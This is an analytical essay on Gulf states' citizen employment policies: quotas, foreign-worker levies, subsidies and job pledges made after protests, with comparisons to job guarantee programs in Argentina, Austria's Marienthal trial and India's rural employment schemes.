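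Oman's newest rules target firms that employ no Omanis. Since April 2025, a foreign-owned company has had to hire at least one Omani within a year of starting business. The government also charges firms less for work permits if they meet their quotas and more if they miss them, which brings Oman closer to an explicit tax on foreign labor.

### Bahrain's fee and the Emirati subsidies

In 2008 Bahrain began charging employers 10 dinars (about $27) a month for each foreign worker, on top of the cost of the permit. Most of the money went to a fund that trains citizens and subsidizes their wages. Firms that paid the fee could employ whomever they liked. The government suspended the fee during the unrest of 2011 and restored it in 2013, at half the rate for a firm's first five foreign workers.

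In theory, a fee on foreign workers is a better design than a quota. Firms that badly need foreigners pay the fee, those that can easily use citizens switch, and the state can see what the policy costs. But Bahrain's fee was far too low to change much. It was about 2% of the median Bahraini's private-sector wage, so it closed very little of the gap with migrants' pay. Planners had wanted a much higher fee, but business owners fought it. A quota can impose a far larger cost without anyone having to state the amount, which may be why governments prefer it.

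The United Arab Emirates combines subsidies and fines in a program called Nafis, which began in 2021. Citizens who take private jobs can receive up to 7,000 dirhams ($1,900) a month on top of their salary, depending on their qualifications. Companies with 50 or more employees must raise the Emirati share of their skilled staff by two percentage points a year. They owe a monthly fine for each citizen they fall short. The fine began at 6,000 dirhams and rises by 1,000 every year, reaching 10,000 in 2026. A company that would otherwise be fined therefore saves money by hiring an Emirati for less than that, even if the employee does no work.

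According to Semafor's *Gulf countries push nationals to take private sector jobs* (2026), Nafis has brought 152,000 Emiratis into private firms. In April 2026 the government extended the program, originally due to end that year, to 2040. The top-ups come from public money, so the government is in effect paying part of the wages of citizens in private firms. The UAE can afford this because it has few citizens and a great deal of oil, but Saudi Arabia could not pay such sums to millions of people.

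### How much of the Saudi recovery is due to quotas?

Saudi Arabia is the main success story for advocates of quotas. Since about 2018, unemployment among citizens has fallen from 13% to 6.5%, and the share of Saudi women who have or want a job has risen from 17% to 34%. The unemployment figure is the latest official one, for the second quarter of 2026, and is slightly higher than in the first quarter but lower than a year earlier. Al-Eqtisadiah's *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة* (2026) reports that the number of Saudis in private jobs is at a record despite the regional conflict.

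Callen's *Demographics Mean That Job Creation Is Top of the Saudi Economic Policy Agenda* reports that registered Saudi employment rose by 690,000 to 4.1 million between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. Private firms accounted for more than 80% of the increase, as their Saudi staff grew from 1.9 million to 2.5 million. The civil service shrank by 70,000, though other public bodies added 191,000.

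The timing makes it hard to credit quotas with most of the rise in Saudi private employment. They began in 2011, and unemployment did not fall for years. In September 2017 the government tightened them considerably and began raising the levy on foreign workers. Yet according to Lopesciolo and colleagues, fewer Saudis had private jobs in 2019 than in 2015 because the economy was weak and the state was spending less. The big increase came after 2021, when the non-oil private economy grew by 30% in real terms and Saudi private employment grew by the same percentage.

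During that boom, employers also added about 4 million foreigners, nearly six for every Saudi they added. Callen points out that the quotas partly explain why both groups grew, because a company that wants more foreigners has to hire more Saudis as well. On this evidence, quotas gave citizens a share of the jobs that growth created, but did not create many jobs when growth was slow.

Levies and subsidies reinforced the quotas by making Saudis cheaper relative to foreigners. By 2020 the levy had reached 800 riyals a month for each foreigner in firms where Saudis were a minority, though manufacturers were exempt. That nearly doubled the monthly cost of a foreigner on the 2016 median wage, from 900 riyals to 1,700. By then a Saudi had to earn 4,000 riyals a month to count in full toward the quota. Cortés and colleagues describe a scheme under which the state could pay half of a new Saudi employee's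 salary, up to 2,000 riyals a month, for two years. With the subsidy, a Saudi earning 4,000 riyals cost the firm 2,000, only 300 more than the foreigner. When the subsidy ended, the gap widened to 2,300.

Quotas and social reform together raised women's employment. Nitaqat gave all-male firms a reason to pay for the separate facilities that the law then required, and a firm that had built them for one woman could hire others at little extra cost. *Big Push Policies and Firm-Level Barriers to Employing Women* concludes that the quotas greatly raised women's employment in this way, and reports that the number of women in private jobs grew more than sixfold between 2011 and 2015. That number started very low, however, and by 2017 only 14% of Saudi women of working age had a job, up from 9% in 2011. About three-quarters of the rise since 2011 came after 2017. The share reached about 30% after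 the government let women drive, relaxed the rules on segregated workplaces and removed most of the legal limits on the work women could do.

Saudi job seekers have also become more open to private work. Between 2015 and 2025, the share who would consider only a government post fell from 60% to 10% among men and from 48% to 22% among women, according to a report by the Saudi labor ministry and the World Bank, cited in Arab News' *Private sector dynamism driving labor market growth in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The ministry has an interest in showing success, but these changes are large, and one would expect them once people saw that the civil service had stopped growing.

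Some of the new jobs counted as private may still depend on the state. Callen cannot tell from the official statistics whether they count companies owned by the Public Investment Fund, the state's main investment fund, as public or private. The fund has set up many businesses in recent years, including developers, airlines and tourism companies. If the statistics count these as private, some of the recorded private hiring is by state-owned companies. Many privately owned contractors also depend on government projects and would have to cut staff if the money ran out.

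The improvement may also be ending. In *Have Saudi Labor Market Reforms Run Their Course?*, Callen averages the volatile quarterly figures over four quarters and finds that unemployment has stayed at about 7% since early 2025, rising for men and falling for women. The share of Saudis who have or want a job has dropped to its lowest level since late 2021, so unemployment would be higher if fewer people had left the labor force. The next phase of Nitaqat aims to put 340,000 more Saudis into private jobs over three years. Callen calculates that the country needs between 880,000 and 1.17 million new jobs for citizens by mid-2029 just to keep unemployment steady, and that private growth of 4% a year would provide only about 400,000 of them.

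### Reserving jobs that AI can do

In April 2026 Saudi Arabia reserved 69 more types of job for its citizens, including secretarial work, data entry and translation, Semafor reported. These choices make sense if the competition is foreign workers. They are office jobs, many of the women looking for work are qualified for them, and firms cannot easily argue that no Saudi can do them.

But AI can now do much of this work. The new rule requires all of a firm's translators to be Saudi, so a firm can comply by buying translation software and employing no translators. The rule even gives firms a stronger reason to automate, because they can no longer hire cheaper foreigners to translate.

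Percentage quotas have a similar weakness. A construction firm with 100 employees and a 6% quota needs six Saudis. If it automates half its jobs, it needs only three, even if it builds as much as before and earns more. To protect citizens' jobs against automation, a government would have to base the quota on something that automation does not shrink, such as the firm's sales. The firm would then have to pay a set number of citizens' salaries for every million riyals in sales, even if it had no work for them.

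## Did guaranteed jobs buy political peace?

Gulf rulers wanted loyalty, or at least quiet, in return for government jobs. Rentier theory explains why they might get it. People who pay taxes have a reason to ask what the government does with their money, and historians trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise more tax. A government funded by oil can tax its citizens very little. If it also employs most of them, they have a salary to lose by opposing it.

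Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated this claim into parts. Low taxes may reduce demands for accountability. Spending on patronage, which includes public jobs, may weaken the pressure for democracy. A rich state can also stop businesses, unions and associations from becoming independent enough to challenge it. Oil money also pays for police and soldiers, who can prevent unrest even when citizens are discontented. Some specialists doubted the tax argument from the start. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but rarely demands for democracy.

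### Oil and democracy across countries

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each government a score from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and estimated how it depended on the country's oil exports five years earlier. In simplified form:

democracy score = −0.035 × oil exports as a percentage of GDP + controls + year effect + error

The controls included income, the Muslim share of the population, and the country's score five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait was in 1995, when fuel exports were about 46% of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which produce little rent, had no such effect.

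The estimate shrank by about 60% when Ross added a separate term for the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula, though it remained statistically significant. Something else about the peninsula may therefore explain much of the pattern there, but it is hard to know what because nearly all its states are rich in oil.

Ross then looked for the mechanism. If oil hinders democracy by keeping taxes low, adding taxes to the equation should reduce oil's estimated effect. It did, by 17%. Adding government consumption, which includes public salaries, reduced the effect by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the effect remained. Government consumption also includes purchases such as medicines and office paper, and none of the tests measured public employment. The study is much better evidence that oil was associated with authoritarian rule than that government jobs explain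 the association.

Ross reported in a footnote to his article that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he controlled for every permanent difference between countries, in effect comparing each country with its own past. This problem later became the center of the debate. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such differences had misled earlier researchers. For example, a country with weak institutions might develop few industries apart from oil and also be more likely to end up with a dictator, without the oil having caused the dictatorship. They collected data going back to 1800, followed countries over time, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

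Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries, so rulers had much less of it to spend. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and five times the rate of those producing more than $500 of oil per person.

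This timing fits the theory that guaranteed jobs bought political peace, since Gulf governments hired fastest after 1973. But oil revenue also paid for subsidies, free hospitals and much larger security forces, and the United States expanded its military protection of the Gulf monarchies in the same years. Comparisons between countries therefore cannot isolate the effect of the jobs.

Kuwait fits the theory poorly. Its government employs a larger share of its citizens than almost any other, yet the country had the strongest elected legislature in the Gulf until the emir suspended parliament in 2024. In November 2011 protesters angry about corruption broke into the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks. A year later tens of thousands of Kuwaitis, many of whom must have had government salaries, marched against a change to the voting rules.

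### Are public employees more satisfied?

If public jobs buy support, citizens who have them should think better of the government than citizens who don't. Nimah Mazaheri, a political scientist at Tufts University, and a team of researchers tested this with surveys in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in April and May 2018. Khan's *Not All Jobs Are Created Equal* summarizes the results Mazaheri presented at a Boston University seminar in 2022.

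The team questioned about 600 Saudis and 560 Emiratis, using quotas to balance the samples by sex, age and province. The Saudi respondents had a median age of 33, and 68% had been to college. The team asked people to rate the government on creating jobs, helping the poor, improving health services and several other tasks.

Citizens who worked in ministries rated the government more highly than citizens without public jobs. Those who worked for other public bodies, such as the courts, viewed it more negatively. If a state salary were enough to win people's support, both groups should have been more satisfied.

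Mazaheri suggested that ministry jobs carry more prestige and security and better chances of promotion, and that employees elsewhere see more waste and corruption. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey could not show that the jobs changed anyone's opinion. Ministry staff were older, richer, better educated and more often male, and people who already liked the government may have been more likely to seek a ministry post or to get one.

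Fear could also explain some of the difference. Both states punish public criticism, and Saudi Arabia arrested several women's rights activists in May 2018, while the survey was under way. An interior ministry employee had good reason to be careful when answering a stranger's questions. The survey also asked how well the government was doing its job, which is different from asking whether citizens should be able to replace it. A respondent could think the hospitals were good and still want a vote, or could dislike the government but see no point in saying so.

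### Oman promises 50,000 jobs

Oman is the best case for studying how a government trades jobs for political quiet over time, because its citizens have protested repeatedly and the government has responded with specific numbers of jobs. Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970 with British help and had to build a state and win support at the same time. Valeri (2015), in *Simmering Unrest and Succession Challenges in Oman*, describes the thousands of new soldiers, police and officials as the ruler's most reliable allies for several decades. The arrangement also required citizens to stay out of politics.

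In January 2011, about 200 people gathered in Muscat, Oman's capital, to protest against corruption and economic hardship. Larger protests began in late February in Sohar, an industrial port whose new factories had raised living costs but brought few benefits to many people living nearby. Young men went to the local office of the manpower ministry, heard again that there were no jobs, and refused to leave. Police arrested them that night and shot a protester dead in the clashes that followed. Crowds occupied a roundabout and renamed it Reform Square, and sit-ins spread to other towns.

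Qaboos quickly ordered the creation of 50,000 jobs. The manpower minister said the state, including the security forces, would provide 35,000 of them and private firms the rest, according to The National's *Jobless Omanis protest outside Sultan Qaboos’s palace*, though news reports often described them all as government jobs. Within about a month, the civil ministries had hired 6,500 people, and the army had recruited more than 2,000 in two weeks.

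Officials later said that they had created at least 44,000 of the 50,000 jobs. The National's *Protests planned in Oman over failure to act on jobs pledge* reported that protesters who were still unemployed did not believe them and planned to march on the civil service offices. Both sides could have been partly right. A member of the government's job creation committee said that some applicants had refused posts in the army, shops and factories, while others had left private firms for better-paid government work. If 37,000 people resigned to compete for the new state posts, as Hertog recounted, the government could have filled every post without helping many of the people at the roundabout. Even so, the government's target of 35,000 posts was far more than the state added in total from 2013 to 2019.

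The promise of jobs didn't end the protests on its own. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oman protests intensify as Sultan struggles to appease demonstrators* reported that it did little to calm people in the first days. The sit-ins went on for about two months. Abouzzohour (2021), in *Oman, Ten Years After the Arab Spring*, records that the government also raised pensions and student allowances, sent tanks into Sohar and placed the city under military control for a week. The unrest had mostly died down by mid-April.

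Qaboos made some concessions to the political demands. He dismissed several ministers, abolished the economy ministry, which many Omanis thought corrupt, and promised limited legislative powers to the elected Consultative (Shura) Council. But he kept nearly all the real power, and political parties remained illegal. In October 2011 he issued a decree restricting freedom of expression, and when activists called for political reform again in the summer of 2012, the authorities detained many of them. Turnout in council elections fell from 76% in 2011 to 57% in 2015, which Abouzzohour reads as a sign that Omanis had lost faith in the promises of political change.

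### The promises of 2018 and 2021

In January 2018, hundreds of unemployed people demonstrated outside the manpower ministry in Muscat, and others protested in Salalah in the south. According to Egypt Today's *Omani government working to create 25,000 jobs*, the cabinet responded that it was closely following a plan to create 25,000 jobs within six months, working with private companies. The cabinet had announced the plan the previous October, and impatience with it probably contributed to the protests.

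The target was nearly three times the pace at which Oman added jobs for citizens between 2013 and 2019. A government can meet such a target on paper by counting everyone firms hire, including replacements for people who leave. More protests followed in December 2018 and January 2019. The government capped the price of regular gasoline and promised a national employment center. Police arrested at least 30 protesters during 2018, according to Amnesty International figures that Abouzzohour cites. She describes the job promises of these years as unfulfilled.

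Protesters returned to the labor ministry's office in Sohar on May 23, 2021, the month after the value-added tax in the government's deficit-cutting plan took effect. Demonstrations spread to more than ten other towns. By the third day Qaboos's successor, Sultan Haitham, had ordered the creation of 32,000 jobs, and two days later the army opened recruitment to unemployed citizens, as AFP's *Oman military steps up recruitment after jobs protests* (2021) reported. TRENDS MENA's *Omani Sultan offers jobs to pacify protests* reported that 12,000 of the jobs would be in government. Private employers were to provide most of the rest, with the state paying them about $500 a month for each Omani they hired.

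At least 65,000 Omanis were unemployed at the time, so even if the government had kept its whole promise, half of them would have remained without work. It may well have delivered the public-sector jobs it promised. Public employment grew by 8% between 2020 and 2023, or roughly 15,000 jobs, though that figure appears to leave out the armed forces, and nobody can tell how many of the posts the state would have filled anyway.

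| Protests | Jobs promised | Government's part | What is known about delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50,000 | 35,000 | Officials reported at least 44,000; protesters disputed this |
| 2018 | 25,000 | Unspecified; plan relied on private firms | Abouzzohour describes the promises as unfulfilled |
| 2021 | 32,000 | 12,000 | Public payroll grew by roughly 15,000 from 2020 to 2023 |

The state's share of the jobs fell from 70% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. With less oil money to spend, the government increasingly promised jobs that other employers would have to provide.

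Omani protesters in 2021 wanted more than jobs. Al Talei reports in *Oman's Protesters Seek Jobs and Reform* that a list circulating online called for ministers to resign and for the government to abolish taxes and restore subsidies. Many young people also wanted the Shura Council to have more power. The sultan responded to the demand for jobs within days but made no comparable offer to strengthen the council.

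### Did the promises encourage more protests?

An unemployed Omani could reasonably conclude from 2011 that protesting works. The government had been telling job seekers it had no jobs for them, but within days of the unrest in Sohar it offered 50,000 posts. Concessions to one group also led others to make demands. When Qaboos raised civil servants' pay in 2011, employees of private firms blocked roads with heavy vehicles to demand the same, according to MEED's *Sultan Qaboos bin Said al-Saeed faces little threat to his rule*. Ennis and al-Jamali (2014), in *Elusive Employment*, found that employment policy over the next three years became a series of improvised responses to unrest, which strengthened the state's position as the main employer and undid incentives for reform.

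Some of the same people were also involved, including Abdulaziz al-Balushi, whom police detained as a protest leader in both 2011 and 2021. Yet three waves of protest in ten years are too few to establish a pattern, and each had its own causes. Youth unemployment was around 30% in 2017, and in 2021 people had just lost jobs in the pandemic while paying a new tax. They might have protested even if the government had offered nothing ten years earlier. Abouzzohour argues that the government's heavy spending in 2011 contributed to the later austerity that people protested against. It did, but the collapse in the oil price after 2014 did far more damage to the budget.

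All three waves included protests outside labor ministry offices, which suggests that people held the state responsible for finding them work. Decades of public hiring would have taught them to expect this even without the promises of 2011.

The promises may have had more influence on what people asked for. The Middle East Democracy Center notes that Omani authorities tend to treat people who protest about unemployment more gently than people who criticize the government. In 2021, police released Abdulaziz al-Balushi a day after arresting him, following a campaign on Twitter. Ibrahim al-Balushi, a prominent human rights defender, had to sign a pledge not to protest or promote protests online before they released him. This difference in treatment gives people with several grievances a reason to mention jobs first. A protester in Sohar who told officials, "I need a job, only a job," may have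 had no other grievance, or may have left others out because they were riskier to raise.

### Citizens without government jobs

Hertog argued in 2025 that Gulf citizens whom the state does not hire now form a separate social class, with economic interests that differ from those of government employees. He sees their exclusion as an important cause of unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Most rentier theorists expected oil states to have weak class politics, since citizens all depended on the same government and had little reason to organize against one another, but Hertog argues that this no longer describes the Gulf.

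In his 2023 essay, Hertog reports that most demonstrations across the Gulf over the previous decade or two had economic motives. Protesters usually wanted government jobs, or more state help in getting better-paid private ones. Employees with secure jobs had much less need of either.

Interests also diverge over migrants. Hertog finds that some labor organizations representing outsiders, who have to compete with migrants for private work, have begun to support migrants' rights, since migrants with more rights are harder to underpay. Alawi al-Mashoor, an Omani activist, made the same argument during the 2021 protests. He told Al Talei that abolishing the sponsorship system would let citizens compete with foreigners on equal terms.

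Solidarity of this kind has limits. In 2011, protesters in Sohar set fire to an Indian-owned supermarket. Ten years later, a report that private firms had hired 38,000 foreign workers in the previous year helped turn job seekers' frustration into anger. An organization's leaders may understand that better rights for migrants would help their members, while the members see only a foreigner doing a job they want.

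Whether outsiders are a class or just people waiting their turn depends on how long they stay outside. The Economic Research Forum found a lack of movement between the two groups across the Arab world, which supports Hertog. But many outsiders live with parents who are insiders, and a father's ministry salary may allow his son to turn down a job in a shop. The two groups' interests conflict in the labor market, but a cut in public pay would hurt both father and son, so the son may well oppose it, even if the government promised to spend the savings on people like him.

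Outsiders' demands also do not necessarily threaten the ruler, since many outsiders are asking for the bargain their parents had. Such protests are consistent with rentier theory, which predicts quiet only while the government keeps paying. Kuwait's marches over voting rules and the Omani civil servants who joined demonstrations in 2011 are harder to explain with the theory.

### Bahrain's divided payroll

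A government that can't employ everyone has to choose whom to hire, and it can choose by loyalty. Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni, while a majority of its citizens are probably Shia. The army, interior ministry and national guard, which account for 55.4% of public wages, are almost exclusively Sunni, according to Hertog's 2023 essay.

As a rough calculation, if Sunnis make up 45% of citizens, receive all the security wages, and get 45% of the other public wages, they would receive about 75% of the total, or nearly four times as much per head as Shia citizens. The true gap between citizens is smaller, because some of the security wages go to Sunni foreigners whom Bahrain recruits into its police and army. But the state evidently rewards one community with many of the jobs whose purpose includes controlling the other. Ross tried to measure spending on patronage and spending on repression separately,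 but in Bahrain's budget they largely overlap.

Unemployed and badly paid young people had protested in Bahrain for years before the 2011 uprising, whose main aim was political. Selective hiring plainly did not keep Shia citizens quiet, and it added to the grievances of those it excluded. But it probably helped the monarchy survive, because the jobs secured the loyalty of the security forces, who cleared the streets with Saudi and Emirati troops in the country to support them.

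The 2011 uprising also removed Al-Wifaq, an opposition movement with strong support among working-class Shia, from formal politics. Al-Wifaq might have negotiated a better arrangement. It had backed the crown prince's labor reforms in the mid-2000s, which made it harder for employers to underpay migrants. Since the uprising, Bahrain's tight budget has shut most young Sunnis out of government jobs as well. Hertog thinks young Sunnis and Shia now share an interest in changing the labor market, although he regards political reconciliation as remote.

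### Who depends on whom?

When most working citizens are on the state payroll, they can make it very risky for a ruler to cut their pay, as the Saudi government found when it cut civil servants' allowances and restored them within months. Kuwaiti public employees, who also had votes and unions, resisted more openly. In April 2016, thousands of Kuwaiti oil workers went on strike against a plan to overhaul public sector pay, and the country's oil output fell by more than half. They went back to work after three days without winning a public concession. But the overhaul stalled, and ten years later the IMF was still urging Kuwait to reform its pay system.

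Oil workers could do this because the state needed their work. If officials in surplus posts go on strike, few people outside the office will notice. Their power comes from their numbers, their votes where they can vote, and the families who would suffer with them. People in make-work jobs would have the same power, which may be enough to protect their salaries, but they could not threaten to stop production.

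Individual employees have much less power. The government can dismiss them for their opinions, and in a country where the state provides most of the good jobs, they may not find another. The clearest evidence comes from Bahrain, where employers dismissed more than 4,000 people during and after the 2011 uprising, many of them for taking part in protests or strikes. Almost half worked in the public sector, and many of the others worked for companies partly owned by the state. Gulf governments find it very hard to dismiss staff to save money, but Bahrain's dismissed them readily when it felt threatened. A commission of inquiry appointed by the king concluded that the strikes were lawful, and the government later reinstated most of those dismissed.

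Oman's police and courts have punished state employees by means other than dismissal. Valeri describes the 2005 arrests of Sultan Qaboos University staff and senior military and civilian officials. The courts imprisoned more than 70 people for belonging to a banned secret organization, which prosecutors accused of plotting to restore religious rule by an imam. The accused said their aims were purely religious. Whichever account is right, the government did not believe that state jobs had guaranteed their loyalty.

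Dependence on the ruler can also leave the ruler badly informed. Omani ministers kept their posts only as long as Sultan Qaboos wanted them there, and a retired senior civil servant told Valeri that the ministers knew about the country's problems but were afraid to discuss them. Local observers believed that Qaboos dismissed several ministers in March 2011 because they had not dared to report how serious the protests were.

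## Do job guarantees work better when the work is useful?

Economists who support job guarantees could reasonably reply that the Gulf never tried their policy. Gulf governments paid more than private employers, often for posts with little to do, so people had no reason to leave. The American economist Hyman Minsky wanted the state to act as "employer of last resort", and L. Randall Wray and Pavlina Tcherneva later developed his idea into the version of the job guarantee that economists know best, which offers useful work at a low fixed wage.

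### How the buffer stock works

A government can steady the price of grain by keeping a buffer stock, buying grain when the price falls and selling it when the price rises. *Beyond Full Employment* (Tcherneva, 2012) describes a job guarantee that does the same with labor.

Suppose a country has a million workers and guarantees anyone a job at $1,500 a month. In a normal year, 970,000 people have ordinary jobs and 30,000 are in the program, which costs $540 million in wages. In a recession, firms lay off 50,000 people, who join the program. Its wage bill rises to $1.44 billion a year, which supports spending in shops when it would otherwise fall. When business recovers, firms offer $1,800 a month and the 50,000 leave, so the bill returns to $540 million without the government having to dismiss anyone.

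If the program paid $3,000 a month, the 50,000 workers would stay, and people with private jobs would apply too. The next recession would then add more people to a payroll that had never shrunk, as happened in the Gulf.

The guaranteed wage also becomes the effective minimum wage, since few people would work for a private firm that paid less. Some supporters want to set it high enough to live on comfortably, though that would draw more people out of ordinary jobs.

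Tcherneva argues that a country with its own floating currency can always afford such a program because it can't run out of its own money. But prices will rise if there isn't enough for people to buy. The argument also doesn't apply to states that have promised to exchange their currency for dollars at a fixed rate, as most Gulf states have.

Another difficulty is that the work has to be both useful and easy to stop. Tcherneva suggests keeping a list of projects that officials can shelve when few people need jobs. A town can postpone planting trees, but it can't close a children's nursery because local firms are hiring. Services that people rely on every day need permanent staff, while it is harder to argue that a community needs work that can wait for years.

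People leave the program because of the pay, not the kind of work. They would also leave a badly paid, useless job when something better came along, so making the work useful has to be justified on other grounds, such as what the workers produce or how the work affects them.

### Argentina's Jefes program

Argentina came closest to trying this design in a deep recession and the recovery that followed. Its economy collapsed at the end of 2001, and unemployment reached 21.5% by May 2002. The government responded with Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar, a program for unemployed heads of household with children or other dependents. Labor ministry economists had modeled it on the American proposals. It paid 150 pesos a month, about half the average income per person, for at least four hours of work a day. Participants ran food kitchens and day care centers, organized recycling, and repaired water and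 sewer systems. Officials had expected 500,000 people, but nearly 2 million joined, or 13% of the labor force. The program cost about 1% of GDP.

As the economy recovered, the Jefes payroll fell by more than 40% from its peak within four and a half years, which Tcherneva sees as the program acting as a buffer stock. This is encouraging, especially since many participants had little education. But Jefes did not admit everyone who wanted a job, so its payroll does not show how many people would have stayed in a true guarantee.

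Tcherneva also points out that about 93% of participants who moved to private firms earned more than 150 pesos there, which suggests that the program put a floor under wages. This is weaker evidence, because Jefes paid 150 pesos a month for half-day work, so someone who moved to a full-time job at 250 pesos earned more per month but less per hour.

*Social Protection in a Crisis* (Galasso and Ravallion, 2003) compared participants with similar applicants who were not yet receiving the money. It estimated that without the program, 26% of participants would have been unemployed, 23% would not have been looking for work, and the other half would have been working, often in odd jobs. The program therefore cut the unemployment rate by about 2.5 percentage points, not the 5.8 that the national statistics office had calculated by assuming that every participant would have been unemployed. On average,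 participants gave up about 50 pesos of other income to earn their 150.

The government also enforced its rules poorly. About a third of participants did not meet the conditions, while around 80% of eligible people in the labor force were not in the program. The work requirement came slightly later than the payments, and local authorities struggled to organize enough work, though 80% of participants told interviewers they had done some.

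An earlier and smaller Argentine program, Trabajar, had strictly required 30 to 40 hours of work a week. About 80% of its workers came from the poorest fifth of the population, compared with 40% of Jefes participants, judged by their incomes before the crisis. Long hours at low pay discourage people who have better options, and would do so even if the work were useless. This helps a government direct money to the poor without investigating anyone's finances.

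By 2005 nearly three-quarters of those who turned up to work in Jefes were women. Officials complained that the program had drawn women into the labor market artificially and called many of them "unemployable". They replaced it with unemployment insurance and training for the men and a cash benefit for mothers that had no work requirement. In a trial of the change in one district of Buenos Aires province, 94% of those eligible agreed to switch to the cash benefit, but in Santa Fe fewer than half did. Some women who switched kept going to their old projects without pay.

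Tcherneva reports that every woman she and Wray interviewed preferred working to receiving a check for the same amount. Both interviewers advocated job guarantees and they visited projects in only two places, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this preference was. The women who kept turning up did so without pay, which is better evidence that they wanted to work.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

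Marienthal, an Austrian settlement, lost most of its jobs when its only large factory closed during the Great Depression. In a study published in 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that many of the unemployed became resigned or apathetic. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their time, contact with others, a part in a shared purpose, a recognized place in society and regular activity.

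Ninety years later, the regional employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The trial ran from October 2020 to March 2024 with a budget of €7.4 million. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who had helped design the trial, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. They earned the minimum that collective agreements set for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, while the average local wage was €3,308. Everyone who received an offer accepted it. Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found work: 45 in the social enterprise, 22 in subsidized jobs and 13 in unsubsidized jobs.

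Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 people into similar pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start work four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had started, its members had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the others. The early group scored 0.68 and the others 0.57 on a 0-to-1 index of the benefits that Jahoda described, which also covers financial strain. Its members felt more active and more recognized, but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or physical health.

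The sample was small, with only 43 people answering the questions about Jahoda's benefits. Much of the improvement could also have come from the money, because the early group's income was 44% higher. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge that they could not compare the job with an unconditional payment of the same size.

In the trial, people in their first nine months of unemployment found work faster in Gramatneusiedl than in similar towns. This suggests that the prospect of a guaranteed job after nine months did not lead people to stop looking for work and wait, as many Gulf graduates wait for a ministry post. Pay probably explains much of the contrast with the Gulf, since the guaranteed job paid less than half the average local wage.

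Kasy and Lehner also found no sign that guaranteed jobs displaced other jobs. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment did not rise to offset it. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well relative to their own forecasts, so the fall could have been due to chance.

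Over three and a half years, participants worked for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in other towns. Subsidized jobs accounted for about 93% of the difference, so the program mostly employed people itself rather than moving them into ordinary jobs. This was largely intended, because many participants had little hope of finding other work. One 60-year-old had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years, and their guaranteed job was to document Marienthal's history for the local museum.

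The authorities spent €1,092 a month on each person, 28% more than in the comparison towns. The extra cost was this low because Austria would otherwise have paid most of these people unemployment benefits. A country that doesn't pay such benefits would face nearly the whole cost.

### India's hundred days

India's rural employment law promised each household up to 100 days of work a year, but participating households averaged only 43 days in the 2025-26 fiscal year, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). The average has stayed between 38 and 52 days since 2008-09. It reached 52 in 2020-21, when the pandemic left many people without other work, as one would expect of a buffer stock. But it reached 52 again in 2023-24, when there was no comparable slump.

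Some households want only a few weeks of work between harvests, so an average below 100 does not prove that officials turned people away. But workers' groups have long complained of rationing. In June 2026 a coalition of them alleged that officials were withholding work and owed people wages, and that facial recognition attendance checks were excluding workers (Nitnaware 2026, *Rural workers’ groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*).

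Even a rationed program can raise private wages, because laborers with another offer can refuse bad pay. Imbert and Papp (2015) compared districts that received the Indian program early with those that received it later, and found that it raised private wages but displaced some private work. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform that improved how the program ran, which officials introduced first in randomly chosen areas. Participating households earned 14% more, and 86% of the gain came from higher private wages and more private work. Kasy and Lehner cite this study as evidence that public employment need not crowd out private jobs.

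Private wages and private employment can rise together when employers have the power to hold pay down. Suppose a landowner employs ten laborers at 200 rupees a day, and an eleventh would come only for 220. If all must get the same pay, hiring the eleventh adds 420 rupees to the daily wage bill, with 220 going to the new laborer and 20 more to each of the others. If each laborer produces 300 rupees' worth of crops a day, the landowner stops at ten. If the government then offers everyone a job at 220, the landowner has to pay the first ten 220 to keep them, so an eleventh costs only 220 more and is worth hiring. If the government paid 400, the landowner would lose money on every laborer and hire no one.

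India's parliament replaced the law in December 2025. The new program, usually shortened to VB-G RAM G, began on July 1, 2026, and promises 125 days of work. But central funding no longer follows demand, and each state gets an allocation instead, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. Most states must also pay 40% of the cost, according to Namma KPSC's *VB—G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026). The central government used to pay all the wages for unskilled work, so a state now has much more reason to approve less of it.

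Central and state governments together expect to spend about 1.51 trillion rupees in the first nine months. Workers have earned an average of 283 rupees a day, according to Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). If 60% of the budget goes on wages, it will pay for roughly 3.2 billion days of work, enough to give about 34 million households nine months' share of their 125 days. The government has issued about 152 million of the cards that households use to claim work, according to Prokerala's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). Many of these households will not want their full share, but the budget could not cover all of them if they did.

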